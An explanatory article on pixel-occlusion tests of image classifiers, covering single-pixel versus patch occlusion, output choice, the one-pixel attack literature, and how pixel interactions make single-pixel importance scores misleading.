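# Pixel-occlusion tests of image recognition: removing single pixels and removing patches

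## What is a pixel-occlusion test, and how is it run?

A pixel-occlusion test is an experiment on an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows. The experimenter covers part of the picture, usually with black or grey, runs the classifier again and measures how much its output changes. If the score for "dog" falls sharply whenever a black square covers the dog's head, either the head mattered to the answer or the square itself lowered the score. Repeating the measurement across the picture produces a map of the regions on which the answer depends.

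Researchers count the pixel-occlusion test among feature-attribution methods, which assign each part of an input a share in a model's prediction. It is one of the simplest of these methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that it needs only black-box access, which means the experimenter can put pictures in and read numbers out without looking inside the model. In the best-known early version, described in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and watched how a neural network's output changed.

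### Pictures, classifiers and scores

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue. Many classifiers take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, which makes 50,176 pixels and 150,528 numbers. The numbers usually run from 0 to 255, and a pixel with three zeros is black. But programs often rescale the numbers before the classifier receives them. *Model Interpretability using Captum*, a tutorial for the widely used machine-learning toolkit PyTorch, first centres the colours on the average of a large photo collection, so 0 then stands for grey. Anyone who covers pixels with 0 should check which colour that is.

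The classifiers in question are mostly neural networks: long sequences of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs, with constants that training has adjusted over many labelled examples. Zeiler and Fergus trained theirs on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Such a network ends in one raw number per class, the logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. A last step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_c is the logit of class c, then

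p_c = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_C)]

where C is the number of classes. Logits of 5 for "dog", 3 for "fox" and 1 for "ball" give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, here "dog", and since softmax keeps the order of the logits it is also the class with the largest logit.

An occlusion test tracks the class score, which is the classifier's output for a single class, either as a logit or as a probability. The experimenter picks the class in advance, usually the correct or the predicted one, and uses it throughout the test. Any other class can also be used. In the PyTorch tutorial, two of the model's top three predictions for one photograph are a dog class and a cat class, and the test can produce a separate map for each.

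### The procedure

Write x for the picture, S(x) for the class score and T for a set of pixels. The test then runs as follows.

1. Run the classifier on the untouched picture and record S(x).
2. Replace the pixels in T with a fill value, such as black, and leave every other pixel as it was.
3. Run the classifier on the altered picture and record S(x with T covered).
4. Subtract: importance of T = S(x) − S(x with T covered).
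5. Restore the pixels in T, choose the next set and repeat until the sets have between them covered the whole picture.
6. Write each difference into an empty grid, at the place of the pixels it belongs to.

The finished grid is the importance map. Experimenters usually overlay it on the picture, with red for positive values and blue for negative ones.

T can be as small as one pixel. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call this case Occlusion-1 and define it as the class score minus the class score with one input feature set to zero. A "feature" may be a single colour value, in which case each pixel needs three measurements. More often T is a patch, a connected block of pixels that the experimenter covers together. The experimenter moves the patch over the picture in fixed steps, left to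 right and top to bottom, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes. If the steps are shorter than the patch's width, neighbouring positions overlap, and a pixel's value is normally the average over all the patches that included it.

In step 5, the experimenter restores the covered pixels, so every measurement compares the same complete picture with a copy that lacks one region. Leaving the covers in place and adding more would be a different experiment, with different results. The experimenter also doesn't retrain the classifier on covered pictures, so the test measures how the existing network responds to the missing region, not how well a new network could learn to manage without it.

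The formula has hardly changed since the early papers. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey write patch occlusion as the same subtraction, with a "reference value" replacing the covered features.

### Reading the values

In the made-up picture from above, the logit for "dog" is 5. Covering the head lowers it to 2, so the head gets a value of +3. Covering a ball in the foreground raises it to 5.4, so the ball gets −0.4. Covering a piece of lawn leaves it at 5, so the lawn gets 0.

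A positive value means that removing the region lowered the class score, and a negative value means that removing it raised the score, so the region had counted against the class. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, show an example with both signs, using a photograph of a cockatoo. The bird's face is evidence for "cockatoo", while parts of its white body are evidence against it. They suggest that the network most likely treats the body as a sign of its second choice, white wolf. This guess could be checked by making a second map for "white wolf", which should have positive values on the body if the guess is right.

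A value of zero is harder to interpret, because it means only that this replacement, made alone, left the score unchanged. The network may ignore the region entirely, or it may use the region but get the same information from nearby pixels when the region is covered. If the region was already black, covering it with black doesn't change the input, so the value is zero however much the network relies on the region.

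Some software, such as the medical imaging library MONAI, returns the probability that remains after each occlusion instead of the drop in score. Low values in its map therefore mark the important places, whereas high values mark them in a map of score drops.

### The number of classifier runs

Each position of the patch costs one run of the classifier. For a picture of n × n pixels, a square window of k × k pixels and a stride (the number of pixels the window moves at each step), the count is

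runs = ((n − k) / stride + 1)²

plus one run for the untouched picture. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels this gives:

| Window | Stride | Positions per side | Classifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 (single pixels) | 1 | 224 | 50,176 |
| 10 × 10 | 1 | 215 | 46,225 |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | 108 | 11,664 |
| 45 × 45 | 9 | 21 | 441 |
| 16 × 16 (no overlap) | 16 | 14 | 196 |

The size of the window has little effect on the number of runs. Going from single pixels to blocks of a hundred pixels saves less than a tenth of the runs if the window still moves one pixel at a time. The number of runs depends almost entirely on the stride, and doubling the stride cuts it to about a quarter. An Occlusion-1 test that treats every colour value separately needs the most runs, 150,528.

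The PyTorch tutorial uses a 45 × 45 window, which does not fit the 224-pixel side exactly in steps of 9, because 224 − 45 is 179, which is not divisible by 9. Captum, the library behind that tutorial, keeps moving the window until it reaches the edge, then cuts off any part that extends past it. That gives 21 positions per side, the last slightly narrower. *Occlusion sensitivity*, from the documentation of another library, Xplique, warns that small patches and strides on a large picture can produce an enormous number of altered copies, while large ones may give a map that is too coarse.

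Computing time used to be a serious obstacle. Zintgraf and colleagues reported that, with a 10 × 10 window and a graphics processor, a picture took an average of 20 minutes with the AlexNet network, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG. Their variant ran the classifier on ten different fillings at each position, or roughly 460,000 runs for a 224 × 224 picture. A test with one fixed colour needs a tenth of that. The runs are independent, so software can save time by processing many altered copies together, although the number of runs stays the same. Xplique processes 32 copies at a time by default, and Captum lets the user set the number.

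### Label, probability or logit

The same occlusion can look decisive or negligible depending on which output the experimenter records.

The label is the crudest choice. It changes only when another class overtakes the first, so the first class can lose much of its support without changing the label. In Zeiler and Fergus's first example, a photograph of a Pomeranian dog, the label stays "Pomeranian" for most positions of the grey square. A map of labels is still useful for showing which class takes over when the first one loses.

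Probabilities do register smaller changes, but they flatten out near 0 and 1. With only two classes, the probability depends on the margin m between the two logits:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

If an occlusion lowers the margin from 10 to 9, the probability falls from 0.99995 to 0.99988, a drop of less than one ten-thousandth, which would be invisible on most colour scales. If another occlusion, on a picture the network is less certain about, lowers the margin from 1 to 0, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.50. This drop is about 3,000 times as large, although the margin fell by 1 in both cases. A map of probabilities for a confidently classified picture can therefore be nearly blank even though the network relies heavily on regions of the picture, and comparing such maps between pictures is risky.

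Logits avoid the flattening because softmax has not yet squeezed them. So do log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which in the two-class case equals the margin exactly. With more classes the two measures part ways. The log-odds of class c work out as

ln(p_c / (1 − p_c)) = z_c − ln(sum of exp(z_j) over all other classes j)

so they compare the logit of the class with those of its rivals taken together. The raw logit takes no account of rivals. In the dog picture, an occlusion might leave the "dog" logit at 5 and raise "fox" from 3 to 4. The raw logit then records no effect at all, while the probability of "dog" falls from 0.87 to 0.72 and the log-odds fall with it. The opposite can happen too. An occlusion that lowers every logit by 2 gives the region a value of 2 on the logit scale, though no probability has changed.

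Zintgraf and colleagues show that the choice between measuring before and after softmax matters on real photographs. For a picture of an elephant, the network's top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps computed before softmax looked much alike for the three classes, since all of them rest on the same general features. The maps computed after softmax differed clearly, and showed that the ears separated the winning kind from the other two. Both sets of maps are correct, but those computed before softmax show what supports a particular kind of elephant, while those computed after softmax show what favours that kind over the rest.

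A probability of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so before converting probabilities to log-odds, Zintgraf and colleagues adjust each probability p to (pN + 1) / (N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K the number of classes. They use base-2 logarithms, so without the adjustment the fall from 0.99995 to 0.99988 lowers the log-odds by about 1.44. With ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures and 1,000 classes, the adjustment shrinks that difference to about 0.13. This restores a good part of the flattening that log-odds were supposed to remove. Computing log-odds directly from the logits, where they are available, avoids this problem.

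Software packages differ in which output they use by default. Xplique's documentation defines the test on the score before softmax, but by default the program uses whatever number the model returns for the class, so a model that ends in softmax produces a map of probabilities. MONAI applies softmax unless the user switches it off. Without knowing which output was used, readers will find a published importance map hard to interpret and even harder to reproduce.

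### Where the test comes from

The idea of measuring a feature's importance by removing it is older than today's image networks. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed a general version, which Zintgraf and colleagues later built on. It removes one feature at a time and compares the classifier's probability for a class when the feature is known and when it is unknown. Most classifiers need a value for every input, so Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko considered three ways to treat a feature as unknown. The first is to mark it as missing, which few classifiers allow. The second is to retrain the classifier without it, which is infeasible for a large network with tens of thousands of pixels. The third is to try the different values the feature could have and average the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to common values. They expressed the difference between the known and unknown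 cases in log-odds and called it the weight of evidence.

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a network that labels photographs correctly has located the object or relies on the surroundings. They used a much simpler method of removal, covering part of the picture with a plain grey square, which they moved systematically over three test photographs. At every position they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the total response of one feature map, which is the grid of responses from a single learned filter. They chose the fifth-layer filter that had responded most strongly to the uncovered picture.

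In the photograph of the Pomeranian, the probability of the correct class dropped significantly when the square covered the dog's face. If the face was covered and a ball in the same picture was not, the label became "tennis ball". The second photograph had the correct label "car wheel". The strongest feature map responded to lettering on the car, but the probability depended most on the wheel. The third photograph showed an Afghan hound with people. The strongest feature map responded to faces, but the probability fell when the square covered the dog. The last two cases show that the strongest response inside a network need not be the one that most affects its classification. Occlusion directly measures how covering part of the image changes the network's output.

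The 2013 preprint contains a further experiment that the 2014 conference version omits. Zeiler and Fergus took five frontal pictures of dogs and masked the same part of the face in each, for example all the left eyes. They then counted how often the direction of the resulting change in the network's internal responses differed from dog to dog. In the fifth layer, the mismatch was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly placed masks. The network therefore seems to respond similarly to the loss of an eye across dogs, although nobody had trained it to recognize eyes. The evidence is thin, because the experiment used only five pictures and the error margins for the nose and the random masks overlap. In the seventh layer, the difference almost disappears (0.068 to 0.069 for the eyes and nose, 0.073 for random masks).

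Zeiler and Fergus concluded from the sliding-square experiment that their network localises objects and does not just use the broad scene. That is a fair reading of the three photographs, but three examples cannot establish how often it holds across 1,000 classes. The paper also doesn't give the square's size or step, both of which affect the map. Later work with a related method suggests some variation between networks. Zintgraf and colleagues compared networks on a photograph of a balloon, and AlexNet, which Zeiler and Fergus had modified to build their own network, appeared to rely more on the surrounding sky than GoogLeNet and VGG did.

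## What happens when one pixel is removed, and what happens when a patch is?

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's method removes one feature at a time, which for a photograph means one pixel. Zintgraf and colleagues doubted that this would work on images, because they expected the loss of one pixel in about 50,000 to make almost no difference to a network. They tested AlexNet with removed windows of different widths k and were surprised to find that removing even a single pixel (k = 1) measurably changed the prediction. Larger windows gave maps that were easier to read, but only up to a certain size.

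Zintgraf and colleagues directly compared removing single pixels with removing patches. They replaced the removed pixels with colours guessed from the surrounding pixels, rather than with black, and the way they made the guess affects how to interpret their results.

### Filling the hole from its surroundings

According to Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, Zintgraf and colleagues objected to grey squares because they feed new information into the model. Their alternative, prediction difference analysis, keeps the sliding window but fills it with plausible content. In their preprint, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016) point out that a red pixel is unlikely in a clear blue sky, so blue is a sensible guess for a missing sky pixel.

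1. Place a larger block of l × l pixels around the k × k window. In the window-size experiment l was k + 4, so a frame two pixels wide normally surrounded the window.
2. Work out from the colours in the frame which colours the window probably contains. For this they used a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve for many values at once), with averages and correlations estimated from about 25,000 patches of ImageNet photographs.
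3. Draw ten random fillings from that distribution and run the classifier on each. The preprint used 20.
4. Average the resulting class probabilities and compare the average, in log-odds, with the probability for the untouched picture.

They call this conditional sampling because the filling depends on what surrounds the hole. They also tried marginal sampling, which copies the filling from the same place in other photographs, regardless of the surroundings. On pictures of an ostrich and a saxophone, with GoogLeNet as the classifier, the conditional maps concentrated more closely on the object, while the marginal maps gave high values to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours.

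Under conditional sampling, a pixel gets a high value only if it matters to the class and is hard to guess. A pixel in the middle of a plain white wall will score close to zero even if the network depends on the wall, because the replacement is white too. Replacing the pixel with black would remove the white even though it is easy to guess.

The method is slow. On VGG, ten fillings per window took over an hour per picture, and the 20 used in the preprint took five hours. Zhou and Kainz counted 501,760 fillings per picture, slightly too many because they allowed one window position for every pixel. Drawing the fillings took about five minutes on their computer, while running VGG on all of them would have taken about 172 minutes. They cut the time by up to a factor of ten with an approximation that averages over the fillings inside the network, so it doesn't need a separate run for each one.

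Zhou and Kainz also doubt the fillings themselves, because ten is a small sample, a normal distribution models natural images poorly, and a narrow frame gives no information about the rest of the scene. Sarpong and Commey note that the method makes more realistic pictures but needs a model of what missing pixels look like, which plain occlusion does not need.

### From one pixel to a large window

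Zintgraf and colleagues used a photograph of an elephant to show the effect of window size. They say that removing a single pixel has a measurable effect, but give no figure, and they interpret this as sensitivity to very small changes. The effect is more surprising than it would have been if they had replaced the pixel with black, because they guessed its replacement from the 24 nearest pixels, which usually gives a colour close to the original.

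The preprint also reports a result for single pixels that the 2017 paper leaves out of its account of window size. When Zintgraf and colleagues kept only the 5% of pixels with the largest values, positive or negative, those pixels traced the outlines of the objects. A map of gradients, which records how much the class score changes when each pixel changes slightly, concentrated on the objects themselves instead.

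It is tempting to conclude that AlexNet recognises objects by their outlines. But the fill could produce much of this pattern by itself. For a single colour value x_i and a fill value f,

S(x) − S(x with x_i = f) = (x_i − f) × (average slope of S between f and x_i)

where the slope is the rate at which the class score changes as that colour value changes. Ancona and colleagues give this formula for f = 0. The importance of a pixel is thus a product of how far the fill moved it and how strongly the score reacts. In an even region, the guess is nearly right and x_i − f is close to zero. At an outline the neighbours belong partly to the object and partly to the background, so the guess is often wrong and x_i − f is large. Outlines would stand out even if the score reacted equally strongly to every pixel. Zintgraf and colleagues did not separate the two factors.

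The formula may also explain why they could make little sense of the signs at k = 1. The guess tends to be too dark on the light side of an outline and too light on the dark side, so x_i − f changes sign across the line. If the slope is the same on both sides, evidence "for" the class ends up right next to evidence "against" it.

A black fill would give a different map. If black is 0, x_i − f is just the pixel's brightness, so bright pixels tend to get large values and black pixels always get zero, wherever the outlines are. The outline result therefore applies to single pixels replaced with a guessed value and shouldn't be expected when they are replaced with black.

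At k = 10 the elephant map became smooth and its signs readable, and Zintgraf and colleagues used that window width for most of their other pictures. Very large windows blurred the map, partly because each pixel's value is an average over all the windows that contain it. Suppose one pixel alone decides the answer, so that every window containing it scores 1 and every other window scores 0. With k = 10, the map shows a blot 19 pixels wide, and a pixel five places to the side of the decisive one still gets a value of 0.5. With k = 50, the blot is 99 pixels wide.

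Zintgraf and colleagues stress that the maps for large windows are more than smoothed copies of the single-pixel map, because removing pixels together can have an effect that removing any one of them alone does not.

As k grew, their design also changed two things at once, removing more pixels and removing each of them more thoroughly. The frame was two pixels wide at every window size, so the middle pixels of a 10 × 10 window lay five pixels from the nearest known colour, and the guess there was much looser than for a single pixel. With a black fill, only the number of removed pixels would grow.

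The figure by Ancona and colleagues is closer to ordinary occlusion, since they covered parts of a photograph with plain grey squares of several sizes. The high values were scattered when the squares were small and concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were bigger. Ancona and colleagues attribute this to the network's nonlinearity, meaning that the effect of removing several features together is not the sum of their separate effects, so the result depends strongly on how many the experimenter removes at a time.

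*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020), a study of how much importance maps depend on their settings, reports a similar effect on ResNet-50, a deeper network than AlexNet. For a photograph that the network labelled "match stick" with a probability of 0.535, the red area marking the flame as positive evidence grew with the size of the sliding patch. Some of that growth must come from the geometry described above, since a larger patch touches the flame from more positions.

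Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, argue that removing pixels one at a time cannot be enough, because the object is still easy to identify with one pixel missing. They also write that patches give better results than single pixels, but they cite Ancona and colleagues for this and report no measurement of their own. The evidence for patches is therefore a few illustrative pictures. These pictures are consistent across different networks and with both grey and sampled fills, which makes the general trend believable, but they don't show how often it holds or at what patch size a map becomes readable.

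Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of window sizes on networks from 2024 to 2026. Recent studies usually choose one size and keep it. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) uses a 5 × 5 window that moves one pixel at a time. It fills the window by adding noise and clipping the result, which mainly turns darker-than-average pixels into the average colour. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark that covers both older and newer types of network, describes occlusion only as a sliding grey or zero-value mask. However, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists the size of the altered regions, the replacement and the choice of class among the design choices that affect such tests.

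The test is worth repeating on newer classifiers. AlexNet and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters over the picture, but many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into tiles and relate the tiles to one another. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) compared both types after deleting blocks 28, 16 or 8 pixels wide at random places. In one set of tests, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from about 97% to about 1% in the harshest condition, while Swin-B, a transformer, still labelled about 90% of the pictures correctly. The experiment measured accuracy with many blocks missing and produced no importance maps. But if networks respond this differently to missing patches, a window size that suited AlexNet may not suit a transformer.

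### When one altered pixel changes the answer

Zintgraf and colleagues found only a small effect at k = 1. A much better-known paper, *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), showed that changing a single pixel can be enough to change the label. One might object that single pixels must therefore matter a great deal, and that a test that finds otherwise is missing something.

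Their attack searches among candidate changes, each described by five numbers: the row and column of a pixel and its new red, green and blue values. It starts with 400 random candidates. In each of up to 100 rounds, it combines the current candidates into 400 new ones, runs the classifier on each altered picture, and keeps the more successful candidate of each old-new pair. The technique, differential evolution, needs only the classifier's output probabilities. A successful attack took between 12,400 and 25,600 classifier runs on average, depending on the network.

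Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of only 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks, AllConv, Network in Network and VGG16, with 500 pictures each. They used both the original test pictures and a version from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, which includes pictures that had been rotated, blurred, clipped or given bad pixels.

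| Network | Accuracy before the attack (Kaggle experiment) | Attack succeeds, Kaggle version | Random pixels succeed, Kaggle version | Attack succeeds, original version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 86.94% | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 87.70% | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 85.45% | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The success rates on the original pictures are less than half as high. Su and colleagues attacked only correctly classified pictures there, whereas the Kaggle sample included pictures that the networks already got wrong. This difference can't explain most of the gap, because even if every misclassified Kaggle picture counted as a success, the rates for the rest would be about 64%, 69% and 57%. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks are more accurate and more confident on the cleaner original pictures. They also made small changes to the networks.

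The misclassified pictures matter more for the random column, where Su and colleagues tried 100 random pixels with random colours on each picture. For AllConv this worked on half the sample, and they conclude that pixels able to change the label are quite common in that network. But VGG16 mislabelled 14.55% of pictures before any pixel was changed, so its random success rate of 15.57% might consist almost entirely of pictures that needed no attack.

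The ImageNet attack targeted AlexNet, the network from the window-size experiment, using 150 pictures of 227 × 227 pixels. Altering one pixel changed the network's answer for 24 of them (16.04%). The winning wrong class had an average probability of only 22.91%, so the network usually gave no class much probability. A longer search might have raised the success rate, because the program got the same number of tries as on CIFAR-10, although each picture had 50 times as many pixels.

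The higher success rates have been cited more widely than the lower ones. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives 70.97%, which differs from the rates in the current version of the paper. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) gives 67.9% for CIFAR-10 without mentioning the altered pictures. For clean, correctly classified pictures of that size, 23% to 35% is the fairer figure. A follow-up, *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), counts an attack as successful only if the classifier had classified the picture correctly beforehand.

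Other researchers have reproduced the effect many times. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies published up to February 2026. Attacks succeeded on pictures ranging from traffic signs to tissue samples. Most of the studies used small or uniform collections of pictures, and only two published their complete code. Nearly all the evidence concerns convolutional networks. Morshed and colleagues found virtually no standardised measurements on vision transformers, and they warn against treating that gap as evidence that transformers are either robust or vulnerable.

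A table in the review includes an entry called "One-Pixel Blackout", which sounds close to single-pixel occlusion. It lists a drop in accuracy from 88% to 69% for medical classifiers built on ResNet-50. The table gives no study for this figure and no method for choosing the pixel. The figure could therefore describe a fixed black pixel or the worst of thousands, which would mean very different things.

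### Sensitivity to a pixel and reliance on it

A picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 1,024 positions, and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. The attacker needs just one that works. Replacing each pixel with black in turn covers only 1,024 of them. The colours that the attack found were also far from the originals, differing on average by 123 to 158 steps per colour channel on a scale of 255.

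A successful attack shows that the classifier is sensitive to some change at that position. An importance map is supposed to show reliance, which means that the pixel's actual content contributed to the answer. Sensitivity doesn't imply reliance. In the earlier dog picture, with logits of 5 for "dog" and 3 for "fox", suppose a pixel in the lawn has a redness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The "dog" logit stays at 5 for any redness up to 0.5, then falls steadily to 2 at full red. Painting the pixel bright red therefore changes the label to "fox". Painting it black, or almost any colour that a lawn might have, leaves the logit at 5, so the original green contributed nothing to the answer even though the classifier is highly sensitive to the pixel.

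Su and colleagues give a real example of this. By changing one pixel, they could make a model classify a photograph of a dog as any of the other nine classes, each with a probability of nearly 100%. The inserted colours probably set off responses that the untouched picture did not, since it is hard to believe that a pixel's original colour had been suppressing airplane, frog and truck all at once.

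Ancona and colleagues draw a related distinction with a formula for the future value of two investments, 1.05 × x₁ + 10 × x₂. A gradient measures how much an extra dollar adds to that value, which is almost ten times as much for the second investment as for the first. But if someone has put 1,000 dollars into the first and 10 into the second, removing the first lowers the future value by 1,050 dollars and removing the second lowers it by only 100. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local measure and the effect of removal a global one. Occlusion is a global measure because it compares the actual input with one that has something missing.

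One argument for treating the attack as a guide to importance is that the vulnerable pixels are not scattered at random. Morshed and colleagues cite a study of 800 CIFAR-10 pictures which found that attacks tend to hit edges and object boundaries with high saliency, meaning that a map of the network's responses marks them as important. This fits the outlines in the single-pixel maps of Zintgraf and colleagues. But when saliency maps consist of gradients, as they often do, they measure sensitivity themselves, so their agreement with the attack is little evidence that the network relies on those pixels.

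Single-pixel occlusion may also lower the score by adding a conspicuous speck, such as a black pixel on a white wall, rather than by hiding something the network relies on. Conditional sampling reduces this problem by inserting only plausible colours, although its guesses are imperfect. A network can still rely on a single pixel. In the attack studied in *One Pixel is All I Need*, someone tampers with the training so that the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pixel appears. Covering that pixel should then remove the answer, so single-pixel occlusion would be the right test for this kind of reliance.

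The number of pixels that can each change the label on their own varies greatly from picture to picture. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) searched for such pixels in 784-pixel pictures of handwritten digits and found 47 in a picture of a 7 and one in a picture of a 2. It then searched for pairs of pixels that change the label together. Many of the pairs it found included a pixel that could change the label alone, but in several, neither pixel could.

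## Why can pixels that matter together score nothing one at a time?

A classifier's answer can depend entirely on a group of pixels even though each pixel in the group scores zero when removed alone, much as the altered pixels in the handwritten digits mattered only in pairs. Three models small enough to work out by hand show how this happens and how single scores can mislead in other ways. In each model, a white pixel has the value 1 and a black pixel has the value 0. All pixels start out white, and covering a pixel sets it to 0.

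### Redundancy, conjunction and cancellation

Suppose nine white pixels form a small bright square, and the class score rises with their total brightness until it reaches a ceiling:

S = min(1, (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₉) / 6)

The nine pixels add up to 9, and 9/6 is more than 1, so the score is capped at 1. Blackening any one pixel lowers the total to 8, but 8/6 is still more than 1, so the score doesn't change and each pixel gets an importance of 0. Blackening three pixels together doesn't change the score either, but blackening four lowers it to 5/6, a loss of 0.17, and blackening all nine lowers it to 0. Single-pixel occlusion therefore produces a blank map, although the score depends only on these nine pixels. The pixels are redundant because together they provide more evidence than a score of 1 requires, so the other eight are enough whichever one is missing.

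A conjunction gives a high score only when every part is present. For example, S = x₁x₂ is 1 while both pixels are white and 0 if either is black. Blackening either pixel alone lowers the score by 1, so each pixel gets an importance of 1. These add up to 2 because they count the same effect twice, while blackening both pixels only lowers the score from 1 to 0. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, give a larger example with objects instead of pixels. Their imaginary classifier scores a "study room" as 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, which is 5 when all three objects are present. Removing only the book lowers the score by 5, and removing only the desk or only the lamp lowers it by 2, so the single scores add up to 9.

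A patch can score zero when the effects of its pixels cancel. For example, the score S = 0.5 + 0.4x₁ − 0.4x₂ is 0.5 when both pixels are white. Blackening pixel 1 lowers it to 0.1, and blackening pixel 2 raises it to 0.9, so their individual importances are +0.4 and −0.4. Blackening both leaves the score at 0.5, so a patch that covers them gets an importance of 0. The individual importances are correct and add up to the joint effect, but the patch's importance doesn't show that both pixels strongly affect the score.

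| Model | Single scores | Their sum | Loss when all the pixels are black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: min(1, sum / 6) | 0 for each of nine pixels | 0 | 1 |
| Conjunction: x₁x₂ | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cancellation: 0.5 + 0.4x₁ − 0.4x₂ | +0.4 and −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

### How redundancy arises in a network

The cut-offs in an ordinary neural network can easily produce a ceiling like the one in the nine-pixel model. In an example from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), one unit computes h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂) and the output is y = 1 − h. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves y at 1. Shrikumar and colleagues call this saturation and warn that occlusion may underestimate any feature whose contribution has reached its limit. Gradient maps don't help, because once the inputs add up to more than 1, tiny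 changes to them don't affect y either.

The redundant parts can be whole patches, and they can lie far apart. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) used inputs with two patches, either of which was enough to produce the exact output, and checked whether attribution methods credited both. Extremal Perturbation, which looks for the smallest region that preserves the output, tended to pick one patch and ignore the other. Occluding one patch at a time would credit neither, because the remaining patch would still produce the same output. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues note in *Restricting the Flow* (2020) that several objects of the same kind give a network redundant evidence for the class. If a photograph shows two dogs, covering one may hardly affect the score for "dog".

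Whether pixels interact depends partly on which output the experimenter records, because patches can be redundant in their effect on the probability even when their effects on the logits simply add up. Suppose there are only two classes, and two patches each add 5 to the margin between the logits, for a total margin of 10. Covering one patch lowers the probability from 0.99995 to 0.9933, a loss of less than 0.007. Covering both lowers it to 0.5, a loss almost 40 times the sum of the two single losses.

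### Writing the output as a sum of effects

A general rule accounts for all three small models by splitting the output into the separate effects of single pixels and the interaction effects of groups. Deng and colleagues have published two versions of this decomposition, and their formulas for patches look incompatible. In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), the importance of a patch includes only effects among pixels that all lie inside it. In the 2023 version, it includes every effect that involves at least one pixel of the patch, even if the other pixels lie outside. The papers also differ on single pixels. The 2021 paper lists Occlusion-1 among the methods that leave out interactions, while the 2023 paper describes it as assigning each interaction in full to every pixel involved.

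Both formulas are correct because they count effects from opposite starting points. Each paper uses a Taylor expansion, which describes a function by its slopes and curvatures at one chosen point. The 2021 paper uses the original picture as that point, so an effect is a change that occurs when pixels are removed from it. Pixels outside the patch don't change, so they can't take part in any effect. The 2023 paper starts from the fully covered picture, so an effect is a change that occurs when pixels are restored. Covering a patch then undoes every effect that needed any of the patch's pixels.

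For two redundant pixels with score S = min(1, x₁ + x₂), counting effects from the complete picture or from a black one gives the same results. In the complete picture, removing either pixel alone leaves the score unchanged, but removing both with a patch lowers it by 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, and the interaction accounts for the whole drop. In a black picture, adding either pixel alone raises the score by 1, and adding both also raises it by only 1, so the interaction is −1. By this count, covering one pixel of the complete picture removes that pixel's effect and the interaction, so the score falls by 1 − 1 = 0. Covering both removes all three effects, so it falls by 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

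Counting from the covered picture gives the more useful rule for occlusion:

loss from covering T = sum of all effects that involve at least one pixel of T

To find the interaction effect of two pixels, reveal them in a picture that is otherwise covered and calculate

effect of the pair = S(both visible) − S(only pixel 1) − S(only pixel 2) + S(neither)

For larger groups, the calculation adds and subtracts the scores of all smaller combinations in the same alternating way. Game theorists call the result the Harsanyi dividend, and Deng and colleagues prove in the 2023 paper that it equals the sum of all Taylor terms for that group. The alternating sum has the practical advantage of needing no slopes. Many networks have sharp corners where a Taylor expansion doesn't strictly apply, so both papers use a smoothed version of the network in their reasoning.

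The conjunction has effects of 0 and 0 for the single pixels and 1 for the pair, so covering either pixel removes the full 1. The cancellation model has effects of 0.4 and −0.4 and no interaction at all. In the nine-pixel model the sums are longer. Each pixel has its own effect of 1/6, and groups of two to six pixels have no interaction, because the score is still rising in step with the brightness. Beyond six pixels the ceiling comes into play: each of the 36 groups of seven has an effect of −1/6, each of the nine groups of eight has +1, and the full group has −3.5. Together the effects add up to 1, as they should. The effects that involve any given pixel add up to

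1/6 − 28/6 + 8 − 3.5 = 0

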